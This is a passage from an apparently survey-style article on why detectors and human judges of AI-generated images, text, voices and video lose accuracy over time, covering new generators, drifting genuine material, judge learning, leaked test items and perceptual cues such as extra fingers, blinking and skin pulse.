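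Some of this decline may be spurious. Chrysidis and colleagues point out that the general-purpose models could have been trained on some of the images. If that happened more often with older images, the early scores are too high. Scoring each model only on fakes newer than its training data would avoid this problem. The decline could also be understated. An image enters the collection only if a volunteer noticed something wrong with it, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. If they are more common now than in 2023, the real decline is steeper.

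Ding, Wang and colleagues published the most recent of these comparisons, *AIGI-26*, in November 2026. They assembled 126,600 fakes from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and matched them with the same number of real images on similar subjects. They tested 15 published detectors as the developers had released them. Most had an accuracy of about 50%, and many labelled almost every image as real. Three of them, AIDE, SAFE and BSF, correctly labelled more than 99% of the real images but detected at most 0.2% of the fakes.

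A detector that calls everything real might only need a lower threshold. Ding and colleagues checked this with average precision, which, like AUC, does not depend on the threshold. Guessing would give about 50% on this set, and no released detector got above 59.2%, so a better threshold would have helped very little. Newer detectors also did poorly. BSF and IAPL both date from 2026, and IAPL was right only 38.8% of the time.

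Ding and colleagues converted every image to JPEG so that no detector could exploit differences in file format. This was sensible, but it may have put some detectors at a disadvantage, because JPEG compression alters the fine pixel patterns that several of them rely on.

### Harder fakes and unfamiliar fakes

A detector can fail on a new generator's output because the output contains fewer traces of its origin, or because the traces are of a kind the detector has never learned to look for. More training data would fix the second problem but might do little about fakes that are actually harder to detect.

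Retraining is a rough way to tell the two apart. Ding and colleagues retrained the same architectures on 12,660 of their images, half of them fake, and tested them on the remaining 240,540. They also tested the retrained detectors on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives accuracies for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Published | As released, on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
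|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 2020 | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| LaDeDa | 2024 | 50.7% | 83.1% | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| AIDE | 2025 | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD | 2026 | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| BSF | 2026 | 50.0% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 62.3% |

The released version of AIDE caught 0.1% of the fakes, but it caught 88% after retraining. The fakes evidently contained traces that AIDE had not learned to use. CNND, a 2020 design, did better after retraining than most of its successors, which suggests that its training data, not its architecture, had gone out of date. Retraining hardly improved BSF, however, so it does not work for every detector.

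The last two columns are more discouraging, because most of the gains shrank and some nearly vanished even though these collections are about as recent as AIGI-26. Before retraining, LTD labelled 96% of real images correctly, but afterwards it labelled 90% of the real images in DailyBench as fake. It had apparently learned something about the AIGI-26 images that did not hold elsewhere. Newer fakes cannot explain its failure on DailyBench, and its errors on real images suggest that the problem was not only due to differences between generators.

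Livernoche and colleagues made a similar comparison using 1,057 real and 163 fake images that had circulated on social media around the 2025 Canadian election. They trained the same architecture, SwinV2, on two collections. The version trained on GenImage caught 4% of the fakes, while the version trained on their own OpenFake collection, which covers generators up to 2025, caught 87%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The comparison may leave out some of the hardest fakes, because the researchers discarded images they could not verify. They now add to OpenFake through OpenFake Arena, an online game in which players try to fool a detector.

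The age of GenImage can't explain the whole difference, because the GenImage version caught an average of 82% of the fakes in OpenFake's own test set, which includes many generators from 2024 and 2025. The subjects of the pictures or the way platforms compress them may also have contributed to its failure on social media.

The OpenFake version also classified every image in the human study correctly, including those from Imagen 3. It had trained on output from all six generators, so this was an easy test. Still, the result shows that images that fool people about half the time can contain enough traces for a machine to identify them. People may be unable to see those traces, or may not have learned what to look for, and the experiment does not show which.

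Chandra and colleagues gave the detectors further training on 60% of the 2024 material and tested them on the rest. The average AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.90 for audio detectors, from 0.55 to 0.70 for video detectors, and from 0.54 to 0.62 for image detectors. The image detectors may have improved least because they had fewer than 1,200 images to learn from. The clearest sign that detectors struggled with unfamiliar material came from videos that appeared to be made by diffusion models, the technology behind OpenAI's Sora. Two of the released detectors were 21.3% less accurate on these than on other videos. After further training, which included some diffusion videos, the gap was 5.4%.

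A fake can be unfamiliar to a detector even if it came from an older generator. Mai, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *EA-Swin*, argue that collections of AI video often go out of date within months because quality improves so fast. In their experiments, however, some detectors did poorly on older generators. One detector, Forgelens, was trained on videos from generators including Kling 2. In testing, it caught 97% of the Kling 2 videos but 47% of those from an earlier Kling model that was not in its training data. A large loss is not inevitable, since the detector that Mai and colleagues designed was 98.7% accurate on the generators it was trained on and 97.4% accurate on the others.

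### When newer text seems easier to detect

In one study of text, newer generators seemed easier to catch, an apparent counterexample to staleness. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected English and Russian texts from 38 language models and trained detectors to find the AI-written passages in texts that mix human and AI writing. They scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the AI passages and is usually right when it flags one. When they plotted F1 against each generator's release date, one detector's score rose by 0.11 per year.

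Tolstykh and colleagues caution against concluding that a generator's age affects detection. The oldest generators in the test, including ruGPT from 2022 and an early Llama model from 2023, were small models that had supplied few of the training texts, while newer ones such as GPT-4o had supplied many. The apparent effect of age was probably due to this difference in familiarity. For a second detector, the trend was less than half as steep and could have been due to chance. The data are too uneven to settle the question, since commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini supplied more than 90% of the texts and the small models supplied only 32 texts.

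Falling scores can also mislead. A detector trained mostly on old generators will score lower with each new release, even if the new output is no harder to detect in itself. A downward trend like the one on X therefore shows that a detector needs replacing, but not that detection is becoming impossible.

Broad training data seems to reduce the problem. Tolstykh and colleagues removed all of one developer's models from the training data, then tested the detector on one of the removed models. They did this for Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama models in turn, and F1 never fell by more than 0.011. This is encouraging for detecting output from unfamiliar generators, but the removed models were from the same period as those that remained, and a generator from two years later might differ more.

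In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (September 2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues varied the age of the generator and the age of the detector separately. They used 15 general-purpose language models in both roles, with no special training for detection. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from prompts matched to 1,000 human texts, then judged the human texts and all 15 sets of AI texts. This produced 233,428 usable judgements. The table shows average accuracy.

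| Texts from | Detectors from 2023 to early 2024 | Detectors from 2024–25 | Detectors from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models of 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models of 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

The age of the detector mattered far more than the age of the generator. The newest detectors scored about 42 points higher than the oldest, while the two later groups of detectors scored three or four points lower on the newest texts than on the oldest. The oldest group had only two detectors, which called most texts human. Their scores didn't fall on newer texts, but only because they had almost no skill to begin with.

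Accuracy understates the effect of newer texts because half of each score comes from the same human texts. The 2026 detectors missed 13% of the texts from 2026 models, about twice the share they missed from the oldest models (7%) and the 2024–25 models (6%). The 2024–25 detectors missed 40% of the texts from both older groups and 48% of those from 2026 models.

Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation here than it was for images. The 2026 detectors had the most trouble with texts from their own generation, and Yuan and colleagues found no general tendency for models to recognise their own writing better than that of their contemporaries. Four of the 15 models were significantly better at it and three were significantly worse. The newest texts may contain fewer signs of AI authorship, although the best detectors still caught nearly all of them. The human texts came from a public collection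 dating from 2024, so the 2026 models may have been trained on them. If so, the average false-alarm rate of 3.6% is lower than it would be on unseen human writing.

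## How genuine material, judges and secrecy also change

A test would become less valid over time even if nobody released another generator. Its false-alarm rate is an average over the genuine items its builders collected, and newer genuine material may be easier or harder to mistake for AI output. The judges may also learn or become more suspicious. If the items are public, some judges may already know the answers.

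### Drift in genuine material

Researchers can no longer be sure that a recent text is human, which makes it hard to measure how human writing affects detectors. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) avoided this difficulty by using text from a decade when people wrote everything. They supposed that language models had become common just after 2010, leaving a detector's builders no later human text to learn from. They sampled 10,000 scientific abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020 and had four current language models produce AI versions. They then trained a detector on AI text and human abstracts from 2010, and tested it on single sentences from each sampled year.

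The detector's false-alarm rate on human sentences rose from 14.1% for 2010 to 26.6% for 2020. Ren and colleagues also tested a popular method by Liang and colleagues that estimates how much of a whole collection is AI-written. It estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences in the 2010 abstracts and 15.1% in the 2020 abstracts, although people had written all of them.

This probably happens because the method learns how often words occur in human text and in AI text, then looks for the mixture of the two that best matches the collection. If scientists in 2020 used certain words more than in 2010, and today's language models also use those words a lot, the best match will include some AI text. The calculation can't account for changes in how people write.

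Real studies usually have human text from much closer to the period they examine, so their errors should be smaller, though they may still matter. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. These detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as a version also trained on unlabelled text from the year being tested did. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram, a commercial detector, came close to the lower estimate. Drift may therefore affect large, professionally maintained detectors less, at least so far.

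Drift in human writing can look like a change in the judge. Suppose the same detector is tested twice on the same AI sentences and catches 90% of them each time, but its false-alarm rate rises from 14.1% to 26.6% because the human writing has changed. Its d' falls from 2.36 to 1.91 and its c moves from −0.10 to −0.33, so the detector appears to have become less accurate and more inclined to label text as AI.

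Genuine photographs change too, because many phones now merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges before saving a picture. A judge who takes smooth skin as a sign of AI could wrongly flag these pictures as AI more often than the ten- to fifteen-year-old photographs in many test sets. A researcher could measure the effect by photographing the same scenes with heavy processing and with as little as the phone allows.

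People may also pick up phrases from the AI text they read, as Ren and colleagues point out. This is harder to fix than ordinary drift, because it can make the two kinds of text more alike. With equal numbers of human and AI texts,

accuracy = ½ (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The total variation distance is the largest gap that any rule could produce between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If the best possible rule flagged 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, the distance would be 0.2 and no detector could be more than 60% accurate. Current AI text is far easier to detect than that. Ren and colleagues' detectors were almost always more than 89% accurate, even on single sentences, when the training data matched the test.

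### The shortage of certified human text

Much new text is no longer purely human, which makes it harder to remedy drift by collecting new human text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

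If a test builder labelled a random sample of these pages "human", about a quarter of the labels would be doubtful. A judge who flags 80% of pages with AI text and 20% of the others would then appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 80% = 34%, because the test would count many correctly flagged pages as mistakes. Choosing websites carefully reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most heavily linked sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked.

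Text from before 2022 has reliable labels, but it is getting old. Paying people to write new text is expensive and requires checking that they don't use a chatbot, and Ren and colleagues note that paid writing differs from ordinary writing. Their remedy was to train the detector on unlabelled text from the test year. This kept its false-alarm rate near 10% from 2010 to 2020, but the adapted detector was worse at catching AI text.

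Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate their detectors' false-alarm rates, and built a statistical model that lets those rates shift afterwards. This is better than assuming the rates stayed the same. But they can't directly check the size of the shift without pages from 2026 that are certified as human-written, so even the 24% figure depends partly on assumptions about how the rates changed.

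### Learning and suspicion among judges

People who see many AI images may learn to recognize them, or may just start calling more pictures fake. Either change raises the hit rate, but if the test items stay the same, learning raises d' (the ability to tell fake from real) and suspicion lowers c (the threshold for calling a picture fake).

Brief training can do both. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) showed 184 people 32 faces, half of them synthetic. Halfway through, 95 participants learned to inspect faces region by region for flaws such as mismatched earrings, while the other 89 could take a break. The trained group's hit rate rose from 57% to 79%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 22% to 37%, so accuracy increased by less than four percentage points. If only 5% of the faces had been fake, accuracy at the same hit and false-alarm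 rates would have fallen from 77% to 64%.

Gray and colleagues gave some participants five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws in synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and included feedback on ten practice items. They compared trained and untrained groups of both ordinary participants and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Untrained ordinary participants judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they judged real faces to be real. Training raised accuracy to about chance among ordinary participants and well above chance among super-recognizers.

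Neither experiment repeated its test items, but *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) did. Its 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two deepfake collections, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC, and then judged the same videos again, seeing the right answer after each judgement. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on FakeAVCeleb and from 60% to 68% on DFDC.

The table gives d' and c for all three studies. The values for Rehman and Hashmi come from group averages, so they are approximate.

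| Judges | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman, trained | 0.94 | 1.15 | +0.30 | −0.24 |
| Rehman, coffee break | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Gray, ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gray, super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Hashmi, FakeAVCeleb | 0.72 | 0.95 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| Hashmi, DFDC | 0.51 | 0.96 | +0.34 | +0.19 |

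For Gray's groups, the "before" figures come from untrained people and the "after" figures from different people who had the training. Rehman's trained group became much more suspicious and only slightly more sensitive. Gray's super-recognizers became much more sensitive and lost their bias towards answering "real". Gray and colleagues confirmed the gain with pairs of faces, where being more suspicious of every face doesn't help. Super-recognizers chose the synthetic face 54% of the time without training and 64% with it, while ordinary participants chose it 42% and 48% of the time.

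Hashmi's participants also gained sensitivity, but they may have just remembered the answers. If so, their memory was poor, since they still got about a third of the videos wrong the second time. In 11% to 12% of cases, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A retest meant to measure skill should either withhold feedback or use new items of the same kind.

The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that a short training programme still helped people 20 days later. The benefit is harder to keep when the generator changes. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a software update can remove the flaws people have learned to look for.

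Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, trained 45 people to notice overall impressions of a face, such as its symmetry and how memorable it was. Mean accuracy on new faces nearly doubled, and a control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. Dawel and colleagues suggest that these impressions may stay useful for longer than individual flaws. But the AI faces came from the StyleGAN family of generators, and in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI faces.

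There is less evidence about everyday exposure. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants who reported more experience with AI images tended to detect them better, though people who are already good at judging images may also be more interested in AI images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found limited improvement over repeated attempts, but its 165 users completed only 233 sessions, so few can have had much practice.

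It is also unclear whether people are growing more suspicious. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, participants called about 44% of faces fake in a study where every face was real. The researchers had warned them that some might be AI-generated, so the result doesn't show how suspicious they were beforehand.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups of participants which answer they favoured when they couldn't decide. In the group that judged everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of the group that judged more sensitive scenes. But their actual answers leaned towards "real". The second group caught only 40% of the AI images but was right 60% of the time overall, so it must have judged about 60% or more of the real images correctly.

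None of these studies gave the same items to people in different years, which would be the best way to measure change among judges. Such a study would need new participants each time, since returning ones might remember the items, and the samples would have to be similar. In the portrait test in Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%, so if a later sample were younger, its higher score could easily be mistaken for learning.

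### Leaked items

Machine judges can score higher on a test without getting better at detection. General-purpose AI models learn from vast amounts of web data, which may include public test sets. A model that has memorized an item and its label can give the right answer without using any feature that separates fakes from real items.

Let h and f be the model's hit and false-alarm rates on unfamiliar items, and suppose it has memorized the answers to a share m of the test. Then:

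measured hit rate = h + m(1 − h)

measured false-alarm rate = f(1 − m)

If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, and its hit rate (h) is 70% and its false alarm rate (f) is 20% on the rest, it will score 76% hits and 16% false alarms overall. Its d' will rise from 1.37 to 1.70, just as it could if the model had become more skilled. Signal detection theory can separate skill from a tendency to suspect deception, but not from memorization.

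Kim and colleagues' benchmark may have this problem. They gave 19 AI models 198 portraits from an earlier experiment with people, reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). The images have been public on the experiment's website since August 2025, and the file structure of its public data release shows which are real and which are AI-made. Anyone gathering training data could have collected the pictures and their labels. The real portraits come from a public Flickr collection, so a model might also recognize some of those photographs.

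Kim and colleagues did not send the models any file names or metadata, so the exposed labels could help only a model that had already learned them in training. They acknowledge that leakage would inflate the models' scores, but add that inflation from the public photographs would strengthen their main conclusion. Inflated scores would weaken that conclusion, because it is that the best models have overtaken young adults. They would strengthen only a finding that the models had fallen short of people.

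Some evidence suggests that the models did not memorize the answers wholesale. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test, mostly with different example pictures, an average of about a quarter of a model's answers changed at least once, and memorized answers should be more stable than that. A better check would compare the exposed portraits with unexposed ones that the same generators made at the same time. Researchers would have to set the unexposed portraits aside at the start, because companies can change or withdraw a generator.

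Test items can also leak to people. Participants in the portrait experiment recruited others through online communities, and the researchers relied on participants to say whether they had taken the test before.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a test set private protects it from memorization, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels, near-identical items or file-size differences that reveal the answers. Outsiders have to trust the people who built the test, who may also be selling a detector. Privacy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the images, but not the labels, to the company that runs it.

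Kim and colleagues published every model's answer to every portrait under random codes and withheld the list that links the codes to the image files. Outsiders can recalculate the scores, but they need the list from the researchers to see which portraits the models got wrong. Withholding the list avoids publishing another answer key while the test is still running, though it can't undo the earlier exposure.

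Delayed release, in which the builders publish everything once they retire the test, allows full checking later, but mistakes may go unnoticed while people are relying on the scores. Delay does less harm here than in many other fields because the fakes will soon be out of date. A sensible arrangement would be to publish a random sample of items at once, let an independent auditor inspect the rest, and release those when the next version replaces them. Outsiders could then see from the sample how the builders made and labelled the items, and could compare models' scores on the published and hidden items to check whether models do better on the published ones.

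### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once and hide each other, so each control below changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

| Cause of staleness | Typical symptom | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| New generators | Hits fall on new fakes, while false alarms stay level | Give the same judges old and new fakes of matched subjects, with the same real items |
| Changed genuine material | False alarms rise on recent real items, while hits stay level | Give the same judges old and recent certified real items, with the same fakes |
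| Changed judges | On unchanged items, d' rises with learning; with suspicion, c falls as hits and false alarms both rise | Give the same unpublished items, without feedback, to new but similar samples of people in different years |
| Leaked items | Hits rise and false alarms fall, but only on exposed items | Give the same judges exposed items and matched items from the same date that the builders kept secret |

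## Which cues people use in images, voices and video

A cue is any feature of an item that a judge uses to decide, such as a sixth finger in a portrait or a missing breath in a recording. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, developed in the mid-twentieth century, distinguishes how well a cue predicts the truth (its validity) from how much judges rely on it (its use). This distinction can help show whether newer fakes are harder to detect or just unfamiliar.

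In the usual statistical version, a researcher fits two weighted sums of the same cues. One predicts whether each item is fake, and the other predicts the judge's answers. The correlation between the judge's answers and the truth is then roughly

G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the first sum, so it is low if the cues predict origin poorly. Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the second sum, so it is low if the judge applies the cues inconsistently. G is the correlation between the two sums, so it is low if the judge gives weight to the wrong cues. A new generator can lower Rₑ or G even if the judge does not change.

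### How a cue loses its validity

Suppose extra fingers appear in 30% of fakes and, because one person's hand may overlap another's, in 1% of real photographs. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 1%, or 30. Someone who thinks an image is equally likely to be real or fake, and then notices a sixth finger, should be 30/31, or about 97%, sure that it is fake.

The developer then updates the generator, and extra fingers appear in only 2% of fakes. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability that an image with extra fingers is fake falls to 67%. If only 5% of images were fake, that probability would fall from 61% to 10%.

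A judge who relied on fingers alone would catch 30% of the fakes before the update and 2% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate of 1% both times. With equal numbers of fakes and photographs, accuracy would drop from 64.5% to 50.5%, even though the judge uses the cue exactly as before. A sixth finger still makes a fake more likely after the update, so a guide that tells people to count fingers is still correct, but it is nearly useless. Normal hands were weak evidence of a photograph even before the update, when they lowered the probability of a fake from 50% to 41%. Afterwards, they lower it to just under 50%.

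### Flaws in the images of 2024

For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website. Their main results concern 599 images, which 37,568 of those visitors judged between February and June 2024. 149 were real photographs, and the other 450 came from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers picked these 450 from more than 3,000 attempts because they did not look fake at first glance.

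People correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d' of about 1.35. These averages leave out 72 images that more than 90% of people got right. Of those, 68 were AI images, so people would have identified a larger share of the AI images in the full set.

The researchers sorted the flaws into five types and looked for them in the 218 images that people had classified correctly less than 80% of the time. They also invited participants to explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and used the language model GPT-3.5 to sort the 34,675 comments.

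| Type of flaw | Examples | Images with the flaw | Comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, garbled lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

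Functional flaws were the most common type in the images, but only a fifth of the comments mentioned them. Participants seem to have looked at bodies first and at tennis rackets and buttons much later, if at all. The comparison is rough, because the comments also covered easier images in which a mangled hand may have been obvious. Kamali and colleagues also do not report how often someone looking for the same flaws would find them in real photographs, so the table does not measure cue validity. They do note that a fisheye lens can make a genuine scene look physically wrong.

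Viewing time clearly affected accuracy, and this is the researchers' best causal evidence because they assigned viewing time at random. After one second, people were correct about 72% of the time on both photographs and AI images. This rose to 77% after five seconds. Accuracy then levelled off for photographs but kept rising for AI images, reaching 82% at 20 seconds. Extra time helped most on images with functional flaws, where accuracy rose by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws.

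The effect of scene complexity is less clear than Kamali and colleagues' summary suggests. They conclude that complex scenes are easier to recognise as fake because they give a generator more chances to make mistakes. People caught 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-length figures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which the researchers considered the most complex. The researchers chose the most convincing attempt at each scene, which may have hidden some of the difference between scene types.

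Choosing which images to use made the fakes considerably harder to detect. For 39 of the chosen images, the researchers generated at least 11 more from the same prompt without selecting among them. The chosen images fooled more people than 84% of the unselected ones.

These findings describe generators that are now at least about three years old. Kamali and colleagues expected the visible errors to change, and developers have an incentive to fix the anatomical flaws that people complain about most. Broad types of error may persist after particular flaws are fixed, since the researchers point out that the older generators behind StyleGAN portraits also made mistakes with faces and colours. But "anatomical flaw" is a wide category, and a person who has learned to look for extra fingers may not notice an ear of the wrong shape. Repeating the count on images from 2026, with matched photographs,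 would show which rows of the table still hold.

### The portraits of 2025

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* tested 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69, who each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026. Half the portraits were real, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. For each generated portrait, the model was given a real one, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and made a picture from that prompt. On average, participants judged 85% of the portraits correctly.

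Livernoche and colleagues found that people caught only 49% of Imagen 3's images, compared with 68% of those from GPT Image 1, the model behind ChatGPT's image tool. In the portrait study, the order reversed: phone users caught a surprisingly high 88% of Imagen 3's portraits and 80% of ChatGPT's. The prompts, subjects and participants all differed between the two experiments. A generator's name alone therefore does not establish which cues its images will contain.

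Accuracy declined by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over a 40-year age difference. Small screens may hide fine detail, but participants chose their own devices, so phone users may also have differed from computer users in other ways.

People who said they saw AI images more often did better, with a rank correlation of 0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers. Confidence in spotting AI images correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. Among phone users, differences in confidence and exposure statistically accounted for roughly a fifth of the decline in accuracy with age, with most of that coming from confidence. But participants rated their confidence after the test, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy they found it.

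Participants also ticked the cues they had used on a checklist. Among phone users, three went with higher accuracy after the researchers allowed for age, sex and the other cues:

| Cue | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Texture | +4.0 points |
| Painting-like look | +2.4 points |
| Feeling or intuition | +1.9 points |

Intuition no longer significantly predicted accuracy once the analysis included confidence, exposure and attitude towards AI. Among the 334 computer users, none of the cues in the checklist analysis remained significant after a correction for testing many at once. Even on phones, adding the three cues to the full analysis explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in accuracy, while age and sex accounted for 26%.

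### Why people's reasons are weak evidence

A tick next to "texture" shows only that a participant chose that word after the test. It doesn't show which part of the face they looked at, on how many of the 20 portraits, or whether they would have answered differently had the skin looked normal. The researchers point out that two people who tick the same box may have noticed different things. A skilled judge might also tick "texture" because it sounds reasonable, in which case the link with accuracy would reflect general skill rather than attention to texture.

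People can also respond to a cue without using it in their verdict. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark any parts of a recording that they suspected were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic recordings. But they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and how mechanical the speaker sounded. Kamali and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier deepfake study, in which viewers noticed flaws but rarely took them as signs of manipulation.

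Response times avoid some of these problems because participants don't have to explain their judgments. Phone users in the portrait study correctly labeled AI portraits about half a second faster than real ones. This would make sense if people stop looking once they find a flaw but have to keep searching a real face, though it doesn't show which flaw they found.

A better test would change only one cue. Researchers could repair the malformed hands in an AI image, show the original and repaired versions to different people, and compare how often each group answers "fake". The difference would directly measure how much people rely on the hands. Adding the same flaw to real photographs would show how easily it misleads people into calling them fake.

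### Blinking

Blinking is the best-known cue to have failed. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, noticed that people in early deepfake videos hardly blinked, whereas a person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute. The generator had few closed eyes to learn from in its training pictures. Li and colleagues estimated that a snapshot taken at a random moment would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time, and people seldom post pictures with their eyes shut.

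The researchers built a program that told open eyes from closed ones with an AUC of 0.99. They also made 49 fake videos but reported no comparable score for telling those from genuine ones, so the cue's validity was uncertain even in 2018.

Li and colleagues correctly predicted that skilled forgers would use better models and more training data to add realistic blinking. *Leveraging Deep Learning Approaches for Deepfake Detection*, a 2023 review, describes newer fakes whose makers had altered the blinking to evade detectors, and University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) reports that generators no longer produced mismatched blinks. Yet *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) still presents abnormal blinking as an effective way to classify deepfakes. Some current fakes may well show abnormal blinking, but without recent counts of it in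 both real and fake videos, nobody can say how well it distinguishes them.

### The pulse in the skin

A heartbeat seemed harder to fake. Fraunhofer HHI's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) explains that each beat sends blood into the face and slightly changes the colour of the skin. People can't see the change, but software can use it to detect a pulse. Several detectors treated a missing pulse as a sign of a deepfake.

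Clemens Seibold, Peter Eisert and colleagues at the institute in Berlin tested this on face swaps, in which one person's face replaces another's while the movements of the original video remain. They filmed volunteers while an electrocardiogram recorded their heartbeats, then swapped faces between the videos. Their software needed ten seconds of video and estimated heart rates in the genuine recordings to within two or three beats a minute. It also found a pulse in the fakes, at a rate close to that of the person in the original video.

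*Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* describes a pulse in deepfakes that nobody had deliberately added. Eisert explains that small changes in skin tone carry over from the original video along with the movements of the face. This explanation applies to fakes made from a video of a real person. A clip generated from a written prompt has no such source, so the experiment leaves open whether checking for a pulse still works on those clips.

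The team proposes using local blood flow instead. Blood reaches different parts of the face at different moments, and the fakes they examined had a believable overall pulse but no believable pattern across the face. A first detector trained on maps of this pattern reached an AUC of 0.87 on part of the team's own data. That is promising, but the missing pulse also looked promising when researchers had tested it only on the fakes that existed then. The team expects attackers to try to imitate local blood flow too.

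### Cloned voices

Listeners have fewer cues than viewers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists features that people can hear, including pitch, pauses, audible breaths, recording quality and the small burst of air in consonants such as "p" and "t", but concludes that unaided listening is still unreliable. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many earlier studies found accuracies between 60% and 80%, depending on the generator, the language and the length of the clip.

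Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether listeners mistake a clone for the original speaker and whether they can tell that a voice is AI-generated. They cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the first test, 304 participants heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, participants answered "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely did so for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same" to every pair. In the second test, another 300 participants heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

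The cues that identify a speaker therefore survive cloning well. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that a recognisable voice does not prove who spoke. These listeners did not know the speakers, though, and a close relative might hear differences that they missed. Listeners were better at judging whether a voice was real when the clip was longer or the speech was unscripted, perhaps because they had more pauses and hesitations to assess.

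People judge some synthetic faces to be real more often than real faces. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it in clones.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with newer voices. The number of players rose from 472 to 1,768, and the number of voice systems from 13 to 138. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in 2021, but accepted 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of real speech.

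Signal detection theory suggests a different reading. If only the players' suspicion had changed, their hit rate in 2026 would have been about 80%. Since it was 71%, d' fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. The newer fakes offer a likely reason. Players caught 61% of voices from commercial services and 66% of those from systems built like language models, compared with 75% from an older design. The real recordings also came partly from newer collections, so some of them may simply have sounded stranger. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company whose voices were among those tested.)

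### Video

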